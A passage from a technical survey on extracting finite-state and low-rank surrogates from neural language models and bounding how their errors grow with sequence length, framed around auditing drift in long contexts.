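The coin example from the spectral method shows how this grouping affects a slow change. The chance of stopping starts at 0.625, falls to 0.583, 0.55, 0.528 and 0.515 after one to four letters, and approaches 0.5. When the algorithm is worked through by hand with *t* = 0.1, the learner first proposes a single state with a stopping chance of 0.625. The string *aaaa* is a counterexample, since 0.515 is more than 0.1 away. If the learner then splits the range of stopping chances in the middle, it ends with three states, with stopping chances of 0.625, 0.583 and 0.539. This automaton still shows the drift, but understates it. It gives a string of ten letters about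 70% of its true probability, whereas the one-state spectral automaton gave a probability that was too small by a factor of 11.

With a tolerance of 0.13, however, the learner would accept its first proposal, and the automaton would not show the drift. An auditor therefore has to choose a tolerance below the smallest change that matters. A tolerance below half that change is safer, because if a surrogate is only known to be within *t* of the model everywhere, one of its states can cover two distributions that differ by up to 2*t*. In the coin example, a single state with a stopping chance of 0.56 is within 0.1 of the true chance after every prefix, although the true chance changes by 0.125.

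A given tolerance can also allow larger errors when the alphabet is large. It limits only the largest difference in probability for any single symbol, which Weiss and colleagues call total variation distance. With many symbols, this difference can be small even when two distributions have little in common. On a competition problem with 20 symbols, the learner accepted a single-state automaton whose top prediction differed from the network's 37.6% of the time. Lowering the tolerance to 0.05 produced an automaton with 152 states and reduced the error to 9.3%.

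### What the method guarantees

Weiss and colleagues prove that, for every prefix in the table and every possible next symbol, the automaton's probability is within *t* of the model's. This guarantee holds even if the auditor stops the algorithm early. The algorithm keeps adding prefixes to the table while it runs, so the guarantee covers more and more strings.

If the automaton also passed a true equivalence query, it would be within *t* of the model after every string, including those outside the table. But Weiss and colleagues only approximate this query, by drawing up to 500 strings at random from the network and from the automaton and comparing the two after every prefix of each string. They accept the automaton if they find no counterexample, so its agreement with the model outside the table is only probable.

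If the automaton and the network disagreed somewhere in more than 0.6% of the network's strings, a random sample of 500 would include at least one such string more than 95% of the time. A sample with no disagreements is therefore good evidence about typical strings, but long strings may not be typical. In some of the test languages, each string has a 5% chance of stopping at every step, so only 0.6% of strings reach 100 symbols and about 1 in 29,000 reaches 200. An automaton that went wrong only after the 200th symbol would pass a test on 500 of these strings 98% of the time. An auditor interested in long contexts should draw the test strings from real long sessions, so that the statistical guarantee applies to sessions of that kind.

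Long prefixes are also slow to enter the table because, when its size is limited, the learner processes the most probable prefixes first, and these are mostly short. In most of the competition runs, it also skipped prefixes whose last symbol had a probability below 0.01. This helps avoid states that the network rarely visits, but it could exclude the rare action by which an agent enters a new mode of behavior. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers one symbol at a time, so small differences can accumulate over a long string.

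### Results on small networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They trained ten of the networks on problems from SPiCe, a sequence prediction competition with artificial and real data. They compared the method with others, including the spectral method, n-gram models and ALERGIA, an older algorithm that learns a PDFA from samples by merging states. The table gives the word error rate, the share of predictions in which the surrogate's most likely next symbol differs from the network's.

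| SPiCe problem | Symbols | Query method | States | Spectral | N-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.084 | 4,988 | **0.053** | 0.096 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 20 | **0.093** | 152 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 10 | **0.080** | 962 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 10 | **0.327** | 675 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.301 | 4,999 | 0.453 | **0.099** | 0.639 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.593 | 5,000 | 0.705 | **0.285** | 0.687 |
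| 7 | 20 | 0.626 | 4,996 | 0.801 | **0.441** | 0.735 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.503 | 4,992 | 0.303 | **0.123** | 0.501 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.651 | 4,987 | 0.845 | **0.348** | 0.810 |
| 14 | 27 | 0.442 | 4,999 | 0.531 | **0.079** | 0.641 |

The query method did best on three small artificial problems, the spectral method had a slight lead on problem 0, and n-gram models won easily on the other six problems. The comparison is slightly uneven because the n-gram models used five million sampled strings and up to 186,601 table entries, while the query learner could keep at most 5,000 prefixes. Weiss and colleagues also report the best result over many model sizes for the n-gram and spectral methods.

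On seven of the ten problems, the learner ended with nearly as many states as the number of prefixes it was allowed. It adds most prefixes only when they match no existing row, so it was still finding new states when it reached the limit. At a tolerance of 0.1, these networks distinguish far more contexts than a person could read in a diagram.

Three other networks had learned artificial languages that require memory of an unbounded history. Two of the languages cycle through nine and five states regardless of the symbols produced. The third has four states, which depend on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are even or odd. The query method recovered all three structures exactly in 15 to 73 seconds. The spectral method also predicted almost perfectly, but its best automata had 80, 49 and 44 states, respectively. The n-gram models got 12% to 19% of predictions wrong because the information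 they need can lie outside any fixed window.

A recovered nine-state cycle counts correctly on strings of any length, but the network might start to miscount after several hundred symbols, and the equivalence queries would rarely have checked strings that long. The surrogate could then be more stable than the network, and an auditor who examined only the surrogate would conclude that the network's behavior never drifts.

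Weiss and colleagues conclude that n-grams keep a strong advantage on natural languages, but the n-gram models they tested looked back at most five symbols. Such a model makes the same prediction after the same five symbols whether they come early or late in a context, so it can't represent drift. An auditor could fit one n-gram model to early text and another to late text and compare them. This would lose the main attraction of a PDFA, that one machine describes the whole course of the behavior.

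### Searching for counterexamples

Random sampling is poor at finding rare disagreements. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) uses the network's internal state to guide the search. It extracts a WFA with Balle and Mohri's version of L*. The learner's table contains real numbers, and a row counts as covered if it is a weighted sum of existing rows. Because a network's outputs are noisy, the method treats small singular values as zero when it checks whether a row is covered.

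To answer an equivalence query, the procedure fits a regression that predicts the automaton's state after a string from the network's state after the same string. It then explores strings, prioritizing those whose predicted states are far from any it has already examined. It stops extending a string if it has already examined enough strings with predicted states near that string's. A string is a counterexample if the network's and automaton's outputs for it differ by at least 0.05.

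Okudono and colleagues compared the guided search with a plain search through strings in order of length, using networks trained on random WFAs with 10 to 20 states and alphabets of 4 to 15 symbols. When the training strings were a uniform sample, the two searches were about equally accurate for the same running time, with mean squared errors of 0.00044 and 0.00042 on outputs between 0 and 1. When the training data excluded certain patterns, which is closer to real use, a guided search with a low limit on repeated exploration did best. Okudono and colleagues suggest that this setting wastes less effort on strings unlike those the network was trained on.

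They also tried a network trained to recognize balanced parentheses and score them by depth, which no WFA can do exactly. The extracted automata handled parentheses nested one level deep, or two levels with a more thorough search. One should expect a finite surrogate to reproduce this behavior up to some depth and be wrong beyond it.

The procedure does not always terminate. To save time, Okudono and colleagues accept the automaton once the most promising remaining string is longer than any that could have appeared in training, which in their experiments meant more than 20 symbols. A drift audit could not use this shortcut, because it needs to examine unusually long strings. The search also relies on a recurrent network's fixed-size state, which determines everything the network does next. Transformers lack such a state, so the method does not apply to them directly.

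### Replacing the tolerance with fixed classes

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) removes the ambiguity in the grouping step. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if every symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both. This relation is transitive, so each prefix belongs to exactly one class and the learner needs no clustering.

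It also allows Mayr and colleagues' algorithm, QuaNT, to replace the table with a faster data structure, a tree. To place a new prefix, the learner appends the suffix stored at each branching point it reaches, queries the model, and follows the branch for the class of distribution it gets back. A prefix that reaches an existing leaf belongs to that state, and a prefix with no matching branch becomes a new state. On random PDFAs with up to about 300 states, QuaNT was up to 60 times as fast as a table-based learner similar to that of Weiss and colleagues, and both learned every automaton perfectly. However, Mayr and colleagues did not test neural networks, and they could answer equivalence queries exactly because they knew the target automata.

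*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives the general theory. It starts from any rule that sorts next-symbol distributions into classes, for example by intervals or by their most likely symbols. Two prefixes are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives distributions in the same class. Equivalent prefixes remain equivalent when the same symbol is added to both, which makes the relation a congruence.

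If the model has finitely many classes of prefixes and equivalence queries are exact, their version of L* always terminates and returns a PDFA with the fewest states needed to reproduce those classes. If the model has infinitely many classes, no PDFA can match it under the chosen rule, so the guarantee does not apply. The same group has used combinations of such rules to study language models with constrained output, including GPT-2.

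They also show that a tolerance can cause worse problems than an arbitrary choice. One of their examples is a model over the single letter *a* whose probability of continuing is 0.4 at increasingly spaced lengths, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and 0.6 at all others. With a tolerance of 0.15, a one-state automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is close enough. But a learner that builds states out of mutually *t*-equal prefixes can never find this automaton. Any two prefixes at the special lengths differ by more than the tolerance in some continuation, so the learner would need infinitely many states. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that learning with tolerances is not yet well understood.

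The one-state solution is troubling for an auditor because it satisfies the tolerance while hiding a swing of 0.2 that becomes rarer as the string gets longer, which is a form of drift. Fixed classes can also hide the swing. If the auditor divides the range into three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 both fall in the middle one, and the algorithm returns a single state. With seven intervals, they fall in different ones, and the number of classes is infinite.

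Fixed intervals also create artificial boundaries. With ten intervals, a probability changes class if it moves from 0.199 to 0.201 but not if it moves from 0.201 to 0.299. Weiss and colleagues considered this approach but worried that it would be too aggressive near the boundaries. In a drift audit, a tiny change near a boundary could look like a move to a new state. An auditor could guard against this by repeating the extraction with shifted intervals and trusting only the changes that appear every time.

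### Exact learning of deterministic weighted automata

Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, stay closer to Angluin's original algorithm. Their table contains the weights of whole strings, as in a Hankel matrix, and two rows match if one is a constant multiple of the other, like the rows for *a* and the empty prefix in the EVEN/ODD machine. Dividing by the constant removes the shrinkage in weight that makes long strings hard to compare. The method works with any weights that allow division, and it returns the smallest deterministic automaton exactly.

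The running time is at most proportional to N⁵ · M² · |Σ|², where N is the number of states, M is the length of the longest counterexample and |Σ| is the number of symbols. Both N and M can be large when a change comes late. An abrupt change at the 5,000th token requires about 5,000 states, and a counterexample that reveals it must be about 5,000 tokens long. N⁵ alone is then about 3 × 10¹⁸, though a typical run could be much faster than this bound.

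The larger obstacle is that the method does not tolerate noise, and a neural model's rows are unlikely to be exact multiples of one another. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that some language models have no efficient finite-state representation, and that in practice one may have to learn a simplified abstraction instead.

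## Can a small automaton imitate a large language model?

No small weighted automaton comes close to matching a large language model's string probabilities, but a similar kind of model fits the logarithms of the language model's next-token probabilities fairly well. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured this fit for several open models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They used only very short texts, so it is still unknown whether the fit holds in long contexts.

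### Why string probabilities don't compress

A small WFA requires a Hankel matrix in which every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a follow-up from six weeks later, explains why real models lack this property. After the opening of an article about a radio station, for example, a model gives almost all its probability to continuations about that station, but it gives those continuations almost none after the opening of an article about a warship. The two rows have almost all their probability in different columns, so neither helps to reproduce the other, and each new article adds about one to the rank.

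Copying is an extreme case. Suppose a model writes *n* random bits and then repeats them in order. Each of the 2ⁿ possible first halves has a different second half, so the Hankel matrix has rank at least 2ⁿ. For 50 bits, a WFA would need about 10¹⁵ states. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model built on logarithms can copy *n* bits, to any desired accuracy, with a state of only *n* + 1 numbers. It stores the bits in its state and reads one off at each later step. Language models often have to repeat names, numbers and code from far back in a context, so the smaller state could matter a lot for long contexts.

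### The logit matrix

A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Golowich and colleagues remove this ambiguity by centering the scores. The centered logit of a token *z* after a text *w* is

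L(z | w) = log P(z | w) − (average of log P(z′ | w) over all tokens z′)

Their extended logit matrix has one row for each history *h* and one column for each pair of a future *f* and a next token *z*. Each entry is L(z | hf), the centered logit of *z* after *h* followed by *f*. A model's logit rank is the highest rank such a matrix can have over all choices of histories and futures.

Here is part of the matrix for the EVEN/ODD machine, with stopping as a third symbol. The first three columns are for the empty future, and the last three are for the future *b*.

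| History | *a* | *b* | end | *b*, then *a* | *b*, then *b* | *b*, then end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.83 | 0.14 | −0.96 | −0.44 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| *b* | −0.44 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.83 | 0.14 | −0.96 |

Every other history gives one of these two rows, so the logit rank is 2. By the same reasoning, a PDFA with *n* states has a logit rank of at most *n*, provided that it never gives a symbol zero probability, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

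Unlike a Hankel matrix of string probabilities, the logit matrix describes only the prediction that follows *hf*, so late changes appear in it at full size, as they do in the table of Weiss and colleagues. The columns for any single token form a Hankel matrix of the function that gives that token's logit after each text.

Some of the low rank comes from the models' design. A typical model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed matrix, so the columns for the empty future have rank at most the length of that vector. Golowich and colleagues show that this does not limit the rank for longer futures. Even if the internal vector had only one entry, that entry could be an unrelated number for each pair of history and future, and a table of unrelated numbers has full rank. The last layer therefore does not explain why a trained model has low rank across many futures.

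### A linear state followed by a softmax

The model that matches this matrix is the input-switched affine network, or ISAN. Jakob Foerster and colleagues designed it as a recurrent network that people could interpret, in *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016). Its state is a vector *x* of *d* numbers. At each step, it draws a token *z* and updates the state:

next-token probabilities = softmax(B · x)
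new state = A(z) · x

A WFA updates its state in the same way, but it may give strings negative weights. An ISAN passes its state through a softmax, so it always gives a valid distribution over the next token. For the EVEN/ODD machine, the state is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The matrix for *b* swaps the two entries, and the matrix for *a* leaves them unchanged. The two columns of B hold the centered logits of the two states.

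Because the update is linear, the logits after any text are the sum of a constant and one contribution from each earlier symbol. In the character-level model of *Input Switched Affine Networks*, the constant corresponded to the overall frequencies of the characters, and characters far back in the text contributed little. An auditor could use this sum to see how much an early instruction still affects a late prediction. Some WFA algorithms also apply, because each token's logit is the output of a WFA. For example, an auditor can check whether two ISANs with fixed matrices always give identical logits. But finding the probability of an event over many steps requires exponentiating the logits, which the standard WFA methods do not cover.

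Golowich and colleagues proved that, for texts of a fixed length *T*, a language model has an exact ISAN with *d* state dimensions if and only if, for every *t* up to *T*, the logit matrix for all histories of *t* tokens and all futures that fit in the remaining *T* − *t* has a rank of at most *d*. To construct the network, they pick *d* histories of each length whose rows generate all the other rows of that length. The state holds the weights on these histories that produce the current history's row, and each token's matrix converts them into weights on the *d* histories picked for the next length.

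In this theorem, the matrices A and B may differ at every time step, which seriously complicates drift detection. Suppose a model ignores everything it has written, but switches from one next-token distribution to another at the 1,000th token. All histories of the same length have the same row, so the rank is 1 at every length, and a one-dimensional network with changing matrices reproduces the switch exactly. With fixed matrices, the network would need about 1,000 dimensions to count the tokens, as a WFA would. In general, Golowich and colleagues' conversion from changing to fixed matrices increases the dimension from *d* to *T* · *d*.

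A low rank at each length is therefore no evidence that a model's behavior is stable. To compare step 5 with step 5,000, an auditor has to use the model's predictions rather than the matrices, because each step may use different coordinates for the state, and the matrix entries could differ completely while the behavior stays the same. A low rank in a single matrix that mixes short and long histories would be more informative. If that rank stays at *d* however long the histories and futures get, the theorem that links a Hankel matrix's rank to the number of states implies that one fixed set of matrices is enough for every step.

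### Measurements on trained models

Golowich and colleagues computed logit matrices for five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: four transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and Mamba-1.4b, a state-space model, which carries a state from token to token as a recurrent network does. They used Wikipedia text for all five models, and also tried scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages with OLMo-1b.

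Each main matrix had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. Including every token in a vocabulary of around 100,000 would have given each matrix about 10 trillion entries, so the matrices included only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future without the history. This could leave out tokens that are likely only because of the history, such as a name that appears in it. However, the results were similar in smaller matrices with 200 tokens per future, or with 50 tokens picked at random.

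The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the *i*th proportional to i^−α. The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 0.5 for most of the other matrices. For OLMo-1b before training, it was about 0.374.

The value 0.5 is a dividing line because it determines whether the squared error stays bounded as the matrix grows. If we keep the *r* largest singular values, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest, and the i-th square is proportional to i^−2α. When α is above 0.5, this sum stays finite as the matrix grows, so for any given relative error, some fixed rank is enough. When α is below 0.5, the sum grows with the matrix, and a good approximation needs a rank proportional to the number of rows. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the required rank would too.

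The trained models have α = 0.536, just on the favorable side of this line, so the relative error falls in proportion to r^−0.036. If that rate held, halving the error would require over 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent when they shrank a matrix to a sixteenth of its entries, and they expect the power law to continue in larger matrices. But they note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. If it eventually fell below 0.5, the conclusion would reverse.

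They also measured the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation. It too fell steadily as the rank increased from 5 to 500. Across OLMo-1b's training checkpoints, the divergence at a given rank dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value. Early training thus creates most of the structure, and later training makes the model slightly harder to approximate.

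None of these experiments tests long contexts. Each history was the first 50 to 200 characters of a 200-character passage, and each future was the remainder of a different passage. The joined texts therefore had at most 350 characters, or about 60 words. The filler text in the ContextEcho experiments was more than 80 times as long. Most of the joined texts also jumped from one article to another, often in mid-sentence, unlike a long conversation or coding session. In the follow-up, histories and futures had between 1 and 20 tokens each.

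Each matrix mixed histories of different lengths, as a drift audit would need, so a change in behavior between the 50th and the 200th character would have had to fit within the same low rank. But this range is far too narrow to support any inference about the 10,000th token.

### Writing one history as a combination of others

If the matrix's rank is much lower than the number of histories, the logits that follow many histories must be close to weighted sums of the logits that follow others. Golowich and colleagues tested whether these relations depended on the particular futures they used. They shuffled all the tokens among the futures to make nonsense, rebuilt the matrix for OLMo-1b, and found much the same relations between the histories. The relations also largely carried over from one trained model to another.

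They then used the relations to generate text. They expressed each of 50 Wikipedia openings as a weighted sum of 40,000 other passages of 8 to 30 tokens. To choose each new token, they ran OLMo-1b on each of the other passages followed by the text generated so far, and combined the logits using the same weights. For the opening of an article about an Oklahoma radio station, one continuation was "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP".

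Over 15 generated tokens, this procedure came closer to the real model in KL divergence than either OLMo-1b restricted to the last five tokens or an earlier checkpoint of OLMo-1b. Fitting the weights using only the next token after each passage worked well for the first generated token but much worse for later ones, which shows why the matrix needs longer futures.

This is good evidence that the linear relations are real, but the procedure is not a small automaton. It runs the original model on thousands of passages for every token, and fitting the weights also required querying the model on the target opening. The match tended to improve after the first few tokens, probably because the model received the generated text directly, and that text mattered more and more compared with the opening. The match is therefore a weak test of whether the combination preserves the influence of much earlier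 text.

A low-rank automaton can still be large. An ISAN with 500 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs a 500-by-500 matrix for each token. Unless the matrices share some structure, that is 25 billion parameters, more than three times as many as OLMo-7b has. An auditor who wants a readable automaton still needs a coarser alphabet.

### Learning a low-rank model from queries

The follow-up gives an algorithm for learning a surrogate of a model whose logit rank is approximately low. The learner can query the model's logits after any text. Samples alone would not be enough, because even a model of logit rank 2 can contain a pattern that is believed to be infeasible to find from samples. In the noisy parity problem, for example, a model outputs random bits and then a final bit that usually indicates whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Histories of the same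 length differ only in whether the subset's count of 1s so far is odd or even, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset from the output. An auditor who has only logs could miss such a dependence however many logs they collect.

The algorithm works in rounds, somewhat like L*:

1. For each length, it samples histories from the model and picks a small set whose rows can approximate the rows of most others.
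2. It compares rows only on a limited set of futures, since the full rows are exponentially long.
3. It draws new texts from the model and checks whether the surrogate predicts the right logits along them.
4. If a prediction is wrong, it adds the future that revealed the error to the set and starts again.

If the model's logit rank is *d*, the learner can meet only slightly more than *d* such surprises for each length, because each one adds a new direction in a *d*-dimensional space. To generate text, the surrogate recalculates the weights for all earlier steps together before each new token, because updating them one step at a time could make them grow exponentially.

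Golowich and colleagues proved that the surrogate can come within any chosen total variation distance ε* of the model, over whole texts of *T* tokens. This is much stronger than a tolerance on each single symbol. Their condition concerns ε, the average absolute error of the best rank-*d* approximation to the logits. Apart from logarithmic factors, it must satisfy

ε ≤ ε*⁹ / (T³¹ · d⁹·⁵ · |Σ|⁴)

where |Σ| is the size of the vocabulary. The number of queries grows as T¹³ · d⁴ · |Σ|⁴ / ε*⁴.

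Real models are far from meeting this condition. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, the average error fell only as d^−0.1 as the rank d rose from 5 to 500. At that rate, halving the error at rank 500 would require a rank 2¹⁰ times larger, or about 500,000, which is over 100 times the number of histories in the experiment. Raising the rank does not help to satisfy the theorem, because each doubling reduces the measured error by about 7% but makes the permitted error more than 700 times smaller.

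The dependence on length is an even bigger problem for a study of long contexts. Doubling the length *T* makes the permitted error about two billion times smaller and requires about 8,000 times as many queries. Golowich and colleagues say that some polynomial dependence on the length and vocabulary size is unavoidable, but they don't know whether the same is true of the rank. The exponents probably reflect the current proof more than the difficulty of the problem. Even so, the theorem provides no useful error bound for any language model in use today.

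They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The rank-4,000 surrogate produced readable text, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". Other passages were less coherent, including one in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper". Two such samples show that the method can run and capture some grammar, but a drift audit would require measuring the surrogate's error.

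Many commercial services provide sampled tokens but not full logits. An auditor can estimate the logits by sampling repeatedly after the same text, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits, because improbable tokens almost never appear. According to the follow-up, some services let users raise the temperature setting, which flattens the distribution. At a high enough temperature, every token appears often enough for an auditor to estimate its logit with a manageable number of samples.

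### From attention to a weighted automaton

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) started from the inner workings of a transformer in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*. They trained transformers similar to BERT, which read a whole text and classify it, to recognize formal languages. They treated the last layer's vector for a special marker at the start of the text as the state, approximated how it changes as the text gets longer, and applied a version of L* to this approximation. They call the state changes a simulation because the transformer processes all the tokens at once and has no such transitions. Their automata only accept or reject strings, so they can't represent a change in probabilities.

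Agarwal and colleagues use a weighted finite automaton (WFA) to approximate a very simple transformer, with one layer, a single attention head, no positional encoding, and no feed-forward networks. Each token *i* has a value vᵢ and a key kᵢ, and the last token also has a query *q*. Attention gives each token a weight wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) and returns the weighted average of the values. An output function maps this average to a single number for the whole string.

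Their first step is to compute the average one token at a time, as a recurrent network would. The network's state holds the logarithm of the total weight so far and the average so far. When a new token arrives, the network calculates the token's share of the new total and updates the average:

new average = share · (new value) + (1 − share) · (old average)

Suppose three tokens have weights 1, 3 and 4 and values 2, 6 and 1. The average starts at 2. The second token has 3/4 of the total weight so far, which moves the average to 5, and the third has 1/2, which moves it to 3. The direct calculation, (2 + 18 + 4) / 8, also gives 3. The paper's output formula divides by the total weight again, which would give 3/8. This looks like a slip, since the update already includes that division, and removing the second division doesn't affect the argument.

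A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the query of the last token. The network therefore needs the last token before it starts processing the text. Keeping a separate average for each possible last token solves this, but only in the first layer. In a second layer, the queries depend on the whole text, and no finite list covers them.

This transformer is also too simple to represent many kinds of drift. Because it doesn't encode position, its output depends only on the last token and the proportions of the different tokens in the text, so the order of the earlier tokens makes no difference. If a text repeats the same ten tokens in a cycle, the output after the 10,000th token is the same as after the tenth. Real transformers encode position and have many layers, and an auditor would want to study the effects of these features, which this transformer leaves out.

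The second step is spectral extraction. Agarwal and colleagues choose a length limit θ, use all strings of up to θ tokens as both prefixes and suffixes, fill in the Hankel matrix with the recurrent network's outputs, and truncate the matrix's singular value decomposition at rank *r*. This step needs only the network's outputs, so an auditor could skip the first step and fill in the matrix directly from a transformer with any number of layers.

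By their theorem, the automaton agrees with the network on every string of up to θ tokens if the table has rank *r*. Otherwise, the error on each string is at most the error of the low-rank cut, measured by its largest singular value, times a factor that depends on θ, the vocabulary and *r*. If the network matches the target distribution exactly, the automaton's total error is at most γ + 2δ, where γ is the sum of the absolute errors over all strings of up to θ tokens and δ is an upper bound on the total probability of longer strings. This total error is twice the total variation distance.

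Both terms are hard to control. The number of strings in the sum for γ grows exponentially with θ, so small errors on each string can add up to a large total. The term 2δ covers the long strings only if the automaton also gives them a total weight of at most δ. The proof sketch does not establish this, and a spectral automaton can give long strings far too much weight. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long strings, which matter most for studying drift.

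Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments with the reduction, even on a toy model. The reason is the size of the table, which has 1.4 million rows and as many columns, or nearly two trillion entries, for an agent with only four types of action and a limit of ten steps. By comparison, the main session in ContextEcho had 9,643 steps.

They argue that this exponential growth in computation reflects a general conflict between capturing what transformers can do and staying tractable. The algorithm of Golowich and colleagues may avoid this conflict, since its computation grows polynomially with the length of the text. It avoids listing every string by assuming a low logit rank and searching for the futures that reveal errors. However, it produces a text sampler rather than a WFA, so an auditor could not use the classical WFA algorithms to verify the sampler or compare it with another surrogate.

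## How do approximation errors grow with sequence length?

A surrogate's small errors on individual tokens can add up to a large error over a long text. How fast they add up depends on what the surrogate has to match and how quickly the influence of past states fades in the process it approximates.

### Three kinds of closeness

A guarantee can cover single tokens, whole texts or one property. Next-token closeness means that the surrogate's next-token distribution is close to the model's after every context. Weiss and colleagues aim for this kind of closeness, within a tolerance *t*. Whole-text closeness means that the two distributions over complete texts are close, for example in total variation distance. Single-property closeness means that the surrogate and the model assign nearly the same probability to one chosen event, such as an agent deleting a file during an episode.

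The total variation distance between two models' distributions over whole texts limits how much the probability of any property can differ between them. Kiefer (2018) notes in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* that this can save work in verification, because one can check a property on one HMM and apply the result to any other within a known distance. If a surrogate deletes a file in 3% of episodes and is within 0.02 of the agent, the agent deletes one in 1% to 5% of episodes. At a distance of 0.1, the agent's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 13%, so estimating the rates of rare events requires a very accurate surrogate.

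A surrogate can match the probability of one event exactly and still be wrong about everything else. But closeness on a single property is much easier to check. If an auditor runs the agent 1,000 times, the fraction of runs in which it deletes a file will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, however long the episodes are.

### From one token to a whole text

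Suppose the next-token distributions of the model and the surrogate are within ε of each other in total variation after every context. Imagine the two writing texts side by side, with their random choices linked so that they pick the same token as often as possible. While their texts are still identical, they differ at the next token with probability at most ε. They therefore still agree after *T* tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The distance between the two distributions over texts is at most the chance that they have parted:

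total variation over T tokens ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ T · ε

With ε = 0.01, the first bound is 0.39 at 50 tokens and 0.99 at 500. Some pairs of model and surrogate reach it exactly. For example, if the model always outputs *a* and the surrogate outputs *b* 1% of the time, the distance after *T* tokens is 1 − 0.99ᵀ.

KL divergences add up too. By the chain rule, the divergence over a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, where the average is over contexts that the model itself writes. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a bound on total variation, with KL in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

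total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 0.5 nats over 50 tokens, and the total variation is at most 0.5. At 200 tokens, the divergence is 2 nats and the bound reaches 1. The bound is uninformative from that length on, because the total variation between any two distributions is at most 1. To keep the bound at 0.06 over the 9,643 steps of the main ContextEcho session, the divergence would have to average less than a millionth of a nat per step.

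Neither route is always better. The surrogate that sometimes writes *b* has a finite KL divergence from the model, but if the two swapped roles, it would be infinite. When the errors are small relative to the probabilities, however, Pinsker's inequality has a clear advantage, because its bound grows with the square root of the length. Suppose the model picks between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the surrogate uses 0.51 and 0.49:

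| Tokens | Bound from per-token total variation | Bound from KL divergence | Actual total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.683 |

The actual distance also approaches 1, because an observer with enough text can tell the two apart by counting tokens. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) studies this limit for automata that never stop. One of its examples is a two-state automaton in which, as in the EVEN/ODD machine, the probabilities of *a* and *b* depend on whether the number of *b*'s so far is even or odd. Two copies that start in different states have a distance of exactly 1 because, by the law of large numbers, their output eventually reveals the starting state.

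Yet no property that a finite automaton can check is certain for one copy and impossible for the other, so a maximal distance between two surrogates does not mean that every simple property differs much between them.

### The probability of a single string

Errors in the probability of one string grow exponentially with its length. Suppose the model gives *a* a probability of 0.5 at every step, and the surrogate gives it 0.4, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. The model's probability for a run of 20 *a*'s is 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million, and the surrogate's is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. The surrogate is wrong by a factor of 1.25²⁰, or about 87. After 100 tokens, the factor is about 5 billion.

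The distributions over whole texts differ far less than the probabilities of a run of *a*'s, where all the errors have the same sign. If the only other token is *b*, the total variation distance between the distributions after 20 tokens is 0.34, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.45.

An auditor who uses string probabilities to compare early and late behavior could easily mistake this accumulated error for drift. Dividing the difference in log probability by the number of tokens removes the effect of length. In this example, this gives 0.22 nats per token for a run of *a*'s of any length.

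### Bounds for learned hidden Markov models

*A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) proved both a whole-text and a next-token guarantee for one learning algorithm. The algorithm estimates the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples at the start of many sampled sequences, and builds a model from them using a singular value decomposition. The proofs assume that the sequences come from an HMM with distinguishable hidden states, which rules out, for example, a state whose symbol probabilities are a mixture of those of other states.

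The number of samples that guarantees a total absolute error of at most ε for whole texts of *t* symbols grows as t²/ε², multiplied by factors that depend on the HMM. Keeping the same guarantee when going from 100 to 10,000 symbols therefore takes at least 10,000 times as many samples.

The sample size required to predict the next symbol does not depend on *t*. At any point in the sequence, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, given all preceding symbols, is at most ε. The two results are compatible because a constant error per symbol still adds up over a text.

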